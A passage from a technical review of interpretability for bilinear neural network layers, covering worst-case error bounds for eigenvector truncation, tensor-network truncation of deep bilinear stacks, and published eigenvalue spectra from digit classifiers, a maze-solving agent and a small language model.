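| The same single eigenvector | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The same 500 eigenvectors, all eigenvalues +0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| The products 0.1x₁x₂, 0.1x₁x₃, …, 0.1x₁x₁₁ | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

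Neither the stacked nor the flattened bound is always smaller, so it makes sense to compute both and use the smaller one. The flattened bound is loose for long, flat tails because it also covers lists of n² numbers that aren't the pairwise products of any input's entries.

Both bounds are cases of a general result about tensors. *Operator Norm Inequalities between Tensor Unfoldings on the Partition Lattice* (Wang, Dao Duc and colleagues, 2016) proves that merging two indices of a tensor never lowers its spectral norm and multiplies it by at most the square root of the smaller index's size. Merging the two input indices gives the flattened bound, which is at most √n times E, or about 23 times E at width 512. Merging the output index with one input index gives the stacked bound, which is at most √m times E when there are no more outputs than inputs. With ten outputs and 512 inputs, the Frobenius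 norm can be up to 72 times E. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) applies the same inequality to the layers of image networks.

### Why the exact value is hard to compute

For a single output, an eigenvalue routine computes the worst error E exactly. For many outputs, E is the spectral norm of a three-index tensor, the largest value of Σ u_a (T_a)_jk x_j y_k over unit vectors u, x and y. Letting y differ from x does not change this maximum, because each tail T_a is symmetric.

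*Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) proves that deciding whether a given number is the spectral norm of a three-index tensor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the tensor's size. The proof turns a graph problem known to be hard into a question about sums of squared quadratic forms, such as |e(x)|².

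A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a clique is a group of points in which every pair has a line. Finding the size ω of the largest clique is NP-hard. In a simplified version of the construction, each point becomes an input and each line between points i and j becomes an output √2 x_i x_j. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the greatest squared length of the output vector on unit-norm inputs is

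max 2 Σ x_i² x_j² = 1 − 1/ω,

where the sum runs over the lines. A triangle gives 2/3, and four points with all six lines give 3/4. Anyone who could compute the worst case for every bilinear layer could therefore find the largest clique in every graph. These outputs can also occur as tails: it is enough to add k extra inputs and give every output k large eigenvalues along them, which truncation then keeps.

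Hillar and Lim also show that approximation to within a relative error of about 1/(2N²) is NP-hard for a tensor of input size N. For N = 1,000, that is one part in two million. The theorem doesn't rule out rougher estimates, and it concerns the hardest tensors, which trained layers may not resemble.

In practice, one can bracket E. Any input gives a lower bound, and a simple search improves it:

1. Choose an output direction u of length one.
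2. Find the unit eigenvector x of Σ_a u_a T_a whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.
3. Compute e(x), rescale it to length one, use it as the new u, and repeat.

The length of e(x) never decreases from one round of the search to the next, but the search can stop at a value below E. That value is a lower bound on E, and if it is close to the stacked or flattened bound, the exact value of E hardly matters.

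### Differences between two logits

A classifier's decision depends only on the differences between its logits. With a τ of 0.05 for each class, the difference between two logits can be wrong by at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If the truncated layer's top class leads every other class by more than 0.10, the exact layer chooses the same class. The whole-vector bound of 0.16 is weaker here. It allows an error of 0.22 in the difference, because the difference corresponds to an output direction with entries 1 and −1, which has length √2.

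For one pair of classes, the exact worst error is again easy to compute, because it is the spectral norm of a single symmetric matrix, which is T₅ − T₃ for the digits 5 and 3. This norm reaches 0.10 only if some input gives the worst error for both tails and the two errors have opposite signs. If every discarded eigenvector of one class is orthogonal to every discarded eigenvector of the other, the norm is 0.05.

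Subtracting first and truncating afterwards is often better. The matrix Q₅ − Q₃ is the interaction matrix of the logit difference. Suppose Q₅ is diagonal with entries 3, 1 and 0, and Q₃ is diagonal with entries 3, 0 and 0.5. Both have the same top eigenvector, with eigenvalue 3, so if we keep only that one from each, the two terms cancel in the subtraction. The truncated layer then gives the two outputs equal logits on every input, with an error of up to 1 in their difference. The difference matrix has diagonal entries 0, 1 and −0.5. Keeping only its top eigenvector leaves an error of at most 0.5, and keeping the top two leaves no error.

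Subtracting two matrices that have each been truncated to k eigenvectors gives a matrix of rank at most 2k. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the worst-case error is no larger if the full matrices are subtracted first and the difference is then truncated to 2k eigenvectors. Patterns that raise both logits equally cancel in the difference matrix, so fewer eigenvectors may be enough.

Pearce and colleagues decomposed the difference between two logits in this way for a task from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to output "True" if an image of a digit closely resembled a particular image of a 1 or its inverse, and "False" otherwise. The logit difference had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity to both the target and its inverse. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues appeared to reflect overfitting and disappeared under stronger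 regularization.

Ten classes have 45 pairs, and truncating each pair's difference matrix separately can give inconsistent results. For example, the truncated difference between 5 and 3 plus the one between 3 and 8 may not equal the one between 5 and 8. Subtracting the average of the ten interaction matrices from each of them before truncating avoids this inconsistency. The subtraction removes the patterns that all classes share, and it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged because it shifts all ten logits by the same amount on any given input.

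### When no output directions are given

All of these methods need someone to choose the output directions. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the whole layer finds directions from the weights alone. Flatten the interaction matrices, rather than their tails, into a matrix with m rows and n² columns. Its SVD gives

f(x) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ (xᵀSᵢx),

where the singular values σᵢ decrease, the output directions uᵢ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each Sᵢ is a symmetric matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1. There are at most m terms. Each σᵢSᵢ is simply the interaction matrix for the direction uᵢ, so the SVD selects output directions and the rest of the analysis proceeds as before.

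If we keep r terms, the flattened remainder has spectral norm σ_{r+1}, and the worst error of the whole output vector is at most σ_{r+1}. This can be pessimistic, since a matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1 may have a much smaller spectral norm. The directions uᵢ are orthogonal, so a second valid bound is

√( Σ_{i>r} σᵢ² ‖Sᵢ‖² ),

where ‖Sᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of Sᵢ. It is exact when only one term is missing.

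Each kept Sᵢ can then have its own eigendecomposition. If tᵢ is the largest eigenvalue discarded from Sᵢ, in absolute value, the total error is at most

√( σ_{r+1}² + Σ_{i≤r} σᵢ² tᵢ² ).

For example, suppose the three kept singular values are 2, 1 and 0.5, the next one is 0.1, and every tᵢ is 0.05. The bound is then about 0.15, compared with 0.10 before truncating the kept matrices.

Pearce and colleagues tried the flattened SVD on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line (mainly 5). The second made a similar split based on the orientation of the stroke in the top half of the image. Some directions mostly concerned a single digit, such as 5 or 6, and the less important ones were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues did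 not find the results much easier to interpret than a separate decomposition for each digit. They expect the method to be more useful with more output classes, but also to require more computation.

An SVD ranks directions by their size in the weights, which may not match what a person wants to explain. The result also depends on the scale of the outputs, so doubling one output generally changes all the directions.

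### Counting the components of a whole layer

If a layer has m outputs, a description that keeps k eigenvectors per output has km eigenvectors in total. For ten digits and k = 10, that is 100 eigenvectors, few enough for a person to look through. The numbers are much larger for language models. The six-layer model of Pearce and colleagues has a width of 512 and 2,048 hidden units per bilinear layer, and its sparse autoencoders have 2,048 features, four times the width. Keeping two eigenvectors per feature gives 4,096 eigenvectors, which contain 2.1 million numbers. The layer has 3.15 million weights, and a third eigenvector per feature would make the description slightly larger than the layer. Pearce and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 16 times as many features as the model's width. At width 512, that would mean 8,192 features and 16,384 eigenvectors for k = 2.

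A few eigenvectors can therefore describe one feature concisely even if the eigenvectors for all the features together don't describe the layer concisely. The 2,048 hidden units already describe the layer exactly, with one product each, and all the features share them. The flattened SVD has at most 512 terms here, however many features the dictionary contains, because the layer's output has only 512 dimensions. Keeping ten eigenvectors per term would still give up to 5,120 patterns, more than the number of hidden units.

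The error bound also gets weaker as features are added. With a τ of 0.05 for each of 2,048 features, the root of the summed squares is 2.3. Feature directions can overlap, so Pearce and colleagues rebuild the layer's output from the features with a pseudo-inverse, a generalized matrix inverse that avoids counting similar directions twice. The error of the rebuilt output is at most E times the spectral norm of the pseudo-inverse, which is 1 if the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other.

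A full eigendecomposition takes on the order of n³ operations, so m outputs take on the order of mn³. For 2,048 features at width 512, this takes minutes on an ordinary computer. For 65,536 features at width 4,096, it takes about 16,000 times as much work, but the matrices are independent, so many machines can share it. Iterative methods reduce the work by finding only the k + 1 eigenvalues of largest absolute value, the last of which is τ. These methods only need to multiply Q by vectors, which can be done with W and V without forming Q.

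The flattened matrix for 2,048 features has 537 million entries, but the SVD doesn't require storing it. The matrix's singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of an m × m matrix whose entries are the inner products of pairs of interaction matrices. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute such inner products directly from the weights, even for deep networks whose full tensor would be too large to store.

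The eigenvectors of different outputs overlap, so a smaller set of patterns shared by all outputs might describe the layer. Tarasov and colleagues review the standard form of this idea, the canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one terms. For a bilinear layer, each term is a product of two linear functions of the input, multiplied by a fixed output vector. Finding the smallest possible number of terms is NP-hard, and for a fixed number of terms, a best approximation may not exist.

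A layer with inputs s and t and outputs (2st, s²), adapted from an example of Hillar and Lim, shows how this happens when each term has to be the square of one pattern, as with eigenvectors. Two products describe this layer exactly, but a description by squares needs three terms. Yet for any large number N, the two squares

N(s + t/N)² · (1, 1/N) − Ns² · (1, 0)

give outputs of 2st + t²/N and (s + t/N)². With N = 1,000, the error on unit-norm inputs is only about 0.001, and a larger N always reduces it further. The price is two enormous terms that almost cancel, neither of which resembles what the layer computes. For a single output, truncation always gives a best approximation with k eigenvectors, but this guarantee doesn't carry over to patterns shared among several outputs.

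## Does the bound extend to networks of several bilinear layers?

A stack of L bilinear layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, which is eight for three layers. The coefficients of a degree-eight polynomial form a table with eight input indices and one output index. This polynomial has no interaction matrix, so the eigenvectors used so far don't exist for it, but a version of truncation works on the table. This truncation also has an error bound, but it bounds the error in the coefficients, and converting it to a bound on the outputs makes it much weaker.

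### A deep network as one tensor

Dooms and colleagues call their stacks of bilinear layers χ-nets, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable" networks. A linear embedding turns the image into a hidden vector, L bilinear layers follow, and a linear unembedding turns the last hidden vector into class scores. With three layers, multiplying everything out gives

χ(x)_k = Σ T_{k,i₁…i₈} x̃_{i₁} x̃_{i₂} ⋯ x̃_{i₈},

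where x̃ = (1, x) is the lifted input and the sum runs over all eight input indices. The tensor T is far too large to store. If we start from a hidden vector of 256 numbers instead of the pixels, T still has 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, coefficients for each class. The three layers that generate it, written as arrays with three indices each, have only 50 million entries in total. These small arrays are the network's cores.

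The small arrays, joined along their shared indices, form a tree-shaped tensor network. The unembedding is at the root. Below it are one copy of the third core, two of the second, four of the first and eight of the embedding, one for each copy of the input. All copies of a core have the same weights. An index shared by two arrays is a bond, and its dimension is the width of the hidden vector at that point. This tree has 15 bonds, with eight above the embeddings, four above the copies of the first core, two above the copies of the second and one above the third. A network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds.

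Cutting a bond splits the tree in two. The indices on one side can label the rows of a matrix, and those on the other side its columns. For one bilinear layer with a single output, separating the two copies of the input gives the interaction matrix Q. Keeping only the leading singular vectors of each bond's matrix therefore extends the truncation of the earlier sections to deep networks, and it leaves their hidden vectors with fewer components.

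The ranking has to account for the whole network. Suppose the first of two layers computes a = 10x₁² and b = 0.1x₂², and the second computes 0.0001a² + 100b². Judged by the first layer alone, a is a hundred times as important as b. But the output is 0.01x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, so nearly all of it comes from b.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues finds the global ranking in three steps.

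1. **Orthogonalise from the input up.** Flatten each core into a matrix with one row per output and factor it as RQ, where the rows of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other. Q becomes the new core. R moves up into the next core, where it multiplies both inputs. The unembedding absorbs the last R.
2. **Diagonalise from the output down.** Compute a Gram matrix G at each bond and find its eigenvectors. At the top bond, G = UᵀU, where U is the new unembedding. Each lower Gram matrix follows from the one above it and the core in between.
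3. **Truncate.** At each bond, keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply them into the arrays on both sides, which reduces the bond's dimension.

The first two steps leave the network's function unchanged. In the small example, step 1 replaces a and b with x₁² and x₂² and moves the factors 10 and 0.1 into the second layer, whose coefficients become 0.01 and 1. In step 2, the Gram matrix at the middle bond has eigenvalues 0.0001 and 1, the squares of these coefficients. Keeping one direction in step 3 leaves x₂⁴, with an error of at most 0.01 on unit-norm inputs.

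For a unit vector v in a layer's hidden space, vᵀGv is the squared Frobenius norm of the part of T that passes through v at one copy of the bond. The eigenvalues of G are therefore the squared singular values of T at that cut. Their sum, the trace of G, is the squared norm of T, and it is the same at every bond because all of T passes through each one. Since the cores are symmetric in their two inputs, all copies of a bond have the same Gram matrix, so one calculation per layer is enough.

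For L layers of hidden width h, the algorithm takes on the order of L · h⁴ operations. Three layers of width 256 take about 13 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to run out first in wide models, because a core has h³ entries. At width 4,096, one core would need 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

This limit may be avoidable. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the norm of a deep network by building Gram matrices from the input upward, using only products of ordinary matrices for each bilinear layer. The same approach should work here, since step 1 changes only the output matrix of one layer and the two input matrices of the next. A program could keep every layer in factored form and never build the three-index core.

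Leys, Meerbergen and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition*, distinguish two ways to truncate a tree. Parallel truncation computes every projection from the original tensor, while sequential truncation computes each one from the tensor reduced by earlier cuts. The sequential method often saves work on large data arrays, and their randomized version ran at least eight times as fast as the standard algorithm on a fluid-dynamics dataset. Dooms and colleagues use parallel truncation, which suits a network with shared weights. Cutting the copies of a bond one after another would generally give each copy different directions, and the result would no longer be an ordinary stack of layers.

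### The guarantee for the whole tree

The method adapts the hierarchical singular value decomposition, which Lars Grasedyck introduced in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2010). Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, state its error bound in a form that applies directly: the squared error of the truncated tensor is at most the sum, over all cuts, of the discarded squared singular values. For a three-layer χ-net, let d₁ to d₄ be the sums of the discarded Gram eigenvalues at the four kinds of bond, from the input up. Then

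‖T − T′‖² ≤ 8d₁ + 4d₂ + 2d₃ + d₄,

where T′ is the truncated tensor and ‖ · ‖ is the Frobenius norm.

The proof needs only right angles. After step 1, truncating a bond is an orthogonal projection of T. For two projections P₁ and P₂,

T − P₂P₁T = (T − P₂T) + P₂(T − P₁T).

P₂ maps the first term on the right to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the two terms are orthogonal and their squared lengths add. Projection never increases length, so the second term is at most as long as T − P₁T. Repeating the argument for all 15 cuts gives the bound.

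A relative error of at most 0.1, meaning ‖T − T′‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖T‖, is guaranteed if the discarded parts add up to at most 1% of the squared norm. An equal split allows each of the 15 cuts about 0.07%. It can be better to discard more near the output, because a direction at the lowest bond counts eight times and one at the top only once. In the small example, the middle bond occurs twice, so the bound counts the missing term twice and gives √(2 × 0.0001), or about 0.014, compared with a true tensor error of 0.01.

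Nobody has to rely on the bound to learn the tensor error of a finished truncation. The truncated network is itself a χ-net, and

‖T − T′‖² = ‖T‖² − 2⟨T, T′⟩ + ‖T′‖²,

where ⟨T, T′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The recursion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues computes all three terms from the weights.

Truncating a single interaction matrix gives the best possible approximation at the reduced rank, but truncating a tree gives only a nearly best one. At each cut, the discarded singular values set a minimum error for any network with the reduced widths. Each of the 15 terms in the bound is therefore at most the best achievable squared error, so the truncated tensor is at most √15, or about 3.9, times as far from T as the best approximation with those widths. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives the constant √(2d − 3) for Grasedyck's method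 on a tensor with d indices. T has eight input indices and one output index, so d = 9 and the constant is also √15.

### An error in the printed condition

Dooms and colleagues print a different rule for choosing how much to cut. In their paper, a truncation has relative error at most ε if every Gram matrix G and its truncated version G′ satisfy

‖G‖² − ‖G′‖² ≤ ε² ‖G‖² / (2^(L+1) − 1),

again with Frobenius norms. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are already squared singular values, and this rule squares them once more, so it adds up fourth powers. The condition of Grelier and colleagues adds up squares, which means that the trace of G is the quantity to control.

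The difference is large when a bond has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Take a Gram matrix with one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, in a three-layer network with ε = 0.1:

| Eigenvalues of 0.01 discarded | Share of ‖G‖² removed (printed rule) | Share of the trace removed | True relative error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06% | 3% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 50% | 0.71 |

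The printed rule allows each cut 0.067%, so it permits discarding six eigenvalues, and the stated error bound is 0.1. The actual error is at least 0.17, because every tensor with the reduced rank at this cut is at least that far from T. The trace rule does not permit discarding any of the weak eigenvalues. The printed rule permits discarding all hundred when ε = 0.39, although the error is then at least 0.71.

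The printed condition therefore does not guarantee the stated precision. Replacing the squared Frobenius norms with traces fixes it. The mistake probably comes from the paper describing the eigenvalues of G as singular values. If G were a matrix of singular values, its squared Frobenius norm would be the right quantity, but the paper's pseudocode computes UᵀU at the top bond, and the eigenvalues of UᵀU are the squares of U's singular values. The mistake doesn't affect the truncation algorithm, because squaring doesn't change the order of the eigenvalues, or the paper's accuracies, which come from running the truncated networks.

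### From tensor error to output error

People usually want to know how far the outputs can move. The output error is the tensor T − T′ multiplied by 2^L copies of the lifted input, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|χ(x) − χ′(x)| ≤ ‖T − T′‖ · |x̃|^(2^L).

This is a true worst-case bound on the whole vector of class scores. It has two costs that a single layer largely avoids.

The first is the length of the lifted input, √2 for a unit-norm x, which the bound raises to the degree of the polynomial. Both this factor and the number of cuts grow with depth:

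| Layers | Degree | Cuts | Squared norm each cut may discard for a relative tensor error of 0.1 | Factor from the lifted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33% | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.14% | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 0.07% | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 0.03% | 256 |

With three layers, the bound multiplies the relative tensor error by 16, so a relative error of 0.1 allows an output error of 1.6 ‖T‖. Bringing the output bound down to 0.1 ‖T‖ would require each cut to discard at most 0.00026% of the squared norm. The factor grows with input length. An input of length 2 lifts to length √5, which raises the factor to 625.

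The second drawback is that ‖T‖ can be far larger than any output. Suppose a three-layer network without biases computes |x|² in its first layer and squares the result in each of the other two. Its output is |x|⁸, which equals 1 on every unit-norm input. The first layer's interaction matrix is the identity, which has Frobenius norm √n for n inputs. Squaring the output also squares the tensor's norm, so ‖T‖ = n², or 65,536 for n = 256. With a relative tensor error of 0.1, the bound then allows an output error of more than 6,500.

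A tensor can even have a large norm and produce zero output on every input. For example, if the first of two layers computes a = x₁², b = x₂² and c = x₁x₂, and the second computes ab − c², the output is always zero, yet T has a Frobenius norm of about 0.87. T stores ab and c² in different entries, and their contributions cancel only when all four input indices receive the same vector. Cutting the direction c would reduce the tensor's norm but change the output from zero to x₁²x₂².

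Symmetrising each layer, as Dooms and colleagues do, doesn't remove this hidden part. Averaging T over every order of its input indices would, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this would require building the full tensor and would destroy the tree. A measure based on random Gaussian inputs, which a later section covers, avoids the problem.

Grelier and colleagues don't face this difficulty because they approximate functions of several independent random variables, each with its own branch of the tree. With a suitable choice of basis, the squared Frobenius norm then equals the average squared value of the function, so a small tensor error means a small average error. In a χ-net, however, all branches receive the same input. The squared norm of T would equal the average squared output only if the eight branches received independent random vectors with uncorrelated entries of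 unit size. The guarantee still bounds the tensor error for neural networks, but it can't be read as a bound on the average output error.

### Following the error through the layers

One can avoid the Frobenius norm by following the error upward through the network. Suppose that truncation replaces the first layer's output y by its projection Py onto the kept directions. Write the second layer's output as B(y, y), where B is linear in each argument and symmetric. Then

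B(y, y) − B(Py, Py) = B(y − Py, y + Py).

Let M be the greatest length of y over unit-norm inputs and E the greatest length of the removed part, y − Py. Let m be the greatest length of B(r, s) over unit vectors r and s, where r is a removed direction. The error after the second layer is then at most 2mEM.

For the earlier network with a = 10x₁² and b = 0.1x₂², removing a gives M = E = 10 and m = 0.0001. The bound is 0.02, and the true worst error is 0.01. Although a can be as large as 10, the second layer multiplies a² by only 0.0001, and the bound includes this through m.

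Each further layer can increase the error. If the hidden vector entering a layer has length at most M and an error of at most e, and the layer's greatest output length on unit-norm inputs is N, then the error in its output is at most Ne(2M + e). With M = N = 1, small errors can roughly double at each layer. In the network that computes |x|⁸, M and N are 1 throughout, and this calculation gives moderate bounds where the tensor norm gives bounds in the thousands.

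Finding M, E and m exactly is hard in general, for the same reason that the worst error of a layer with many outputs is hard to compute. The stacked and flattened bounds for such layers give safe upper values. The two approaches can also be combined by using the global algorithm to choose which directions to remove, then the layer-by-layer calculation to bound the effect on the outputs.

A bound on the change in the class scores also limits the change in the training loss. Classifiers are usually trained on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the class scores has length at most √2, so if truncation moves an input's score vector by at most δ, the loss on that input changes by at most √2 δ.

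### What the algorithm found in a trained network

Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-layer χ-net with hidden width 256. They trained it for 20 passes over SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, after converting the images to grayscale and adding random noise. The network reached about 85% accuracy on test images, while a purely linear model reached 23%.

They then compared the global algorithm with an ordinary singular value decomposition of each core on its own. For each bond they report an effective dimension, a smooth count of the directions that matter:

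| Bond | Each core on its own | Global algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the cores is close to low rank on its own, but much of their apparent complexity lies in directions that have little effect on the class scores once the layers are joined. The architecture guarantees part of this. Only ten class scores depend on the hidden vector at the last bond, so at most ten of its directions can matter, however many the third core produces. With four bonds of width 256, this alone makes 246 of the 1,024 dimensions, or 24%, removable without error.

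The size of the gap also depends on whether one uses the singular values or their squares. With one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares is 60.5. The same formula applied to the squared singular values gives about 4. If the global figures came from Gram eigenvalues, which are squared singular values, and the local ones from the singular values themselves, the squaring would account for some of the gap.

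The numbers at the first two bonds are very small because about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices comes from products with the constant input. Multiplying a feature by a constant only rescales it, so these layers mostly add up features linearly. Most branches of the tree then carry only the constant, which dominates the count. Dooms and colleagues note that an effective dimension below 2 would mean a fully linear model. When they leave the constant out, they find an effective dimension of about 14 in every layer. They suspect this number reflects the complexity of the dataset, but one network on one dataset isn't enough to confirm this.

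The most direct evidence came from the truncated networks, where removing about 70% of the dimensions left test accuracy unchanged and removing about 90% lowered it only slightly. Both reductions are far larger than the 24% that the ten class scores explain. However, these results are for test images and do not bound the error on other inputs.

The loss stayed nearly flat as large parts of the network were removed, dipped when about 90% of the dimensions were gone, and rose sharply beyond that. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but they guess that the network combines a core of general rules with a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only some of these correlations upsets a balance among them, while removing them all helps. One could test this by also measuring the loss on the training images. If the tail mainly stores accidents of the training set, removing it should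 help less on those images than on new ones, or not at all.

Because the early layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could also return to eigenvectors. For each digit, the third core and the unembedding together define an interaction matrix for z, the hidden vector that enters the third layer. The team traced this matrix's leading eigenvectors back to the pixels through the linear part of the first two layers. The strongest positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of its digit, and the second often shows the digit's most prominent stroke. The single-layer bound τ|z|² holds exactly for this matrix, but it doesn't cover the step back to the pixels, which leaves out the products between features in the first two layers.

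## Do the eigenvalues of trained bilinear models fall off quickly?

For a single layer, the worst error on a unit-norm input is τ, so keeping only a few eigenvectors is accurate for every such input only if the remaining eigenvalues are small. A layer with 512 inputs can have 512 equal eigenvalues or only one nonzero eigenvalue, so we have to examine trained weights to learn which case is closer to what happens in practice.

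Some researchers have published eigenvalues, from which τ can be computed directly. Others truncated a layer and measured the model's accuracy or the correlation between the truncated and exact outputs. Those measurements apply only to the inputs tested and don't bound the error on other inputs.

### Eigenvalues of digit classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier that maps the 784 pixels to 512 numbers, passes them through one bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and outputs ten class scores. Each digit has its own interaction matrix with 512 eigenvalues. For four of the digits, they plot the 20 largest positive and 20 most negative eigenvalues and label a few of them. They conclude that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are non-negligible.

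The labeled values give a lower limit on τ for very short descriptions:

| Digit | Labeled positive eigenvalues | Labeled negative eigenvalues | Eigenvectors kept | τ is at least | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14, 0.11, 0.09 | −0.15, −0.13, −0.10 | 5 | 0.09 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.12 | −0.22, −0.14, −0.12 | 4 | 0.12 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.14, 0.11, 0.10 | −0.18, −0.16, −0.13, −0.10 | 6 | 0.10 | 56% |
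| 6 | 0.15, 0.13, 0.10 | −0.17, −0.14, −0.12 | 5 | 0.10 | 59% |

The first few eigenvalues decline slowly. Keeping four to six eigenvectors still leaves a worst-case error of more than half the largest eigenvalue. Most of the decline happens further down the list, where the plots have no labels. The plots also omit 472 of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit.

Whether a τ of 0.10 is large also depends on the length of the layer's inputs. In one worked example from Pearce and colleagues, a single eigenvector adds 3.88 to a class score. If its eigenvalue is about 0.15, like the largest positive ones in the table, the embedded image must have a squared length of at least 26. For another input with a squared length of 26, a τ of 0.10 would allow an error of up to 2.6 in the score.

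Pearce and colleagues show the leading eigenvectors for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten classes. These eigenvectors pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The paper doesn't show the eigenvalues, so how quickly they fall off is unknown.

The shortest spectrum that Pearce and colleagues print comes from the challenge task, in which a network judges whether its input resembles a particular image of a 1 or the inverse of that image. The difference between the "True" and "False" logits has eigenvalues of 0.19, −0.04, 0.02 and −0.02, with the rest close to zero. Keeping one eigenvector gives a τ of 0.04, about a fifth of the largest eigenvalue, and an error between −0.04 and 0.02 on a unit-norm input. Keeping two gives a τ of 0.02. This network has biases, so if the eigenvalues belong to the lifted matrix, the bounds on unit-norm inputs are twice as large. Pearce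 and colleagues report that the first eigenvector alone is enough to perform the task. The labels depend on similarity to a single image, so a good solution should have one large eigenvalue. Recognizing a handwritten 5 involves several strokes and several ways of ruling out other digits, and its spectrum is correspondingly longer.

### Accuracy after truncation

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues truncated an MNIST classifier of width 300. Keeping ten eigenvectors per digit, counting those with positive and negative eigenvalues together, gave accuracy within 1% of the full model's, and the loss of accuracy shrank roughly exponentially with the number kept. The longer paper repeats the test for widths from 30 to 1,000, with five training runs at each width and up to 30 eigenvectors per digit. The first few eigenvectors gave similar accuracy at every width, while the narrower models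 tended to have lower rank. Thirty eigenvectors per digit are the full set for a model of width 30 but only 3% of the set at width 1,000.

Pearce and colleagues also write that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowers accuracy by just 0.01%. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so this is a difference of one image. They don't say how many eigenvectors they kept, and the accuracy axis of the accompanying plot stops at 0.1%, so readers can't check the claim against it.

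These results are good evidence that the leading eigenvectors account for most of the accuracy in classifying digits, but much weaker evidence that the tail is small, because a classifier's prediction depends only on which score is highest. Suppose the exact scores for the digits 5 and 3 are 6 and 1, and the truncated scores are 3.5 and 2. Both versions output 5, so the accuracy doesn't change, even though truncation changes the score for 5 by 2.5.

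Test images also occupy a small part of the input space. If none of them contains much of a discarded pattern, dropping that pattern does not lower test accuracy, even if its eigenvalue is large. But a small τ guarantees that the full and truncated layers choose the same class on every input where the truncated layer's top class leads by more than 2τ|x|².

#### A maze solver with a long tail

A game-playing network shows how weakly task performance and the size of the tail can be related. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) describes Bimpala, a version of the IMPALA architecture trained with rewards (reinforcement learning), with bilinear layers in place of ReLU layers. Some of these are bilinear convolutions, which apply the same pair of small filters at every position of an image. Bimpala matched and sometimes beat a ReLU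 version on four simple video games, including one in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze.

Oozeer and colleagues found a dense spectrum for the directions that select the mouse's actions, with one very large positive eigenvalue and many others that they consider relevant. When they kept only one eigenvector per action, the agent still solved nearly 100% of the mazes, even though the discarded eigenvalues were far from negligible.

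In a stronger example, they removed the entire last bilinear convolution and ran the agent on 20 fixed mazes with a limit of 200 steps. The agent still solved them, so the success rate can hardly measure how accurately the layer has been approximated. The average number of steps was more sensitive. It rose when the layer was removed and returned to normal when they kept two eigenvectors per output channel. But each channel of this layer is a single product of two filters, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping both restores the layer exactly instead of truncating it.

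### The negation circuit

In language models, researchers usually have to find meaningful output directions before they can compute a spectrum. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders. Their best-known example is the negated-sentiment feature in the fourth layer of a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories.

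The feature activates on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't", and it raises the probability that a positive word such as "good", "safe" or "nice" comes next. One of the stories that activates it most is about a girl whose mother tells her to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe. The context before "not" suggests something bad, so the word after it should be positive. Pearce and colleagues call this the not-good feature. The same layer has a not-bad feature, which makes words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad" more likely. The output directions of the two features are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

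The layer computes the not-good feature from interactions between input features. The 15 strongest involve inputs that include features for dangerous actions, crashes and worried characters. Features that predict negative words interact strongly and positively with features for negation, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The one positive-sentiment feature among these inputs interacts with the opposite sign.

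The two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, account for this pattern. Let v₊ and v₋ be their eigenvectors. In an idealized version of the circuit, the negative-sentiment direction is s = (v₊ + v₋)/√2 and the negation direction is n = (v₊ − v₋)/√2. Both have length one and they are at right angles. The two eigenvectors then give these outputs:

| Input | Squared projection on v₊ | Squared projection on v₋ | Output |
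|---|---|---|---|
| s, negative sentiment alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| n, negation alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
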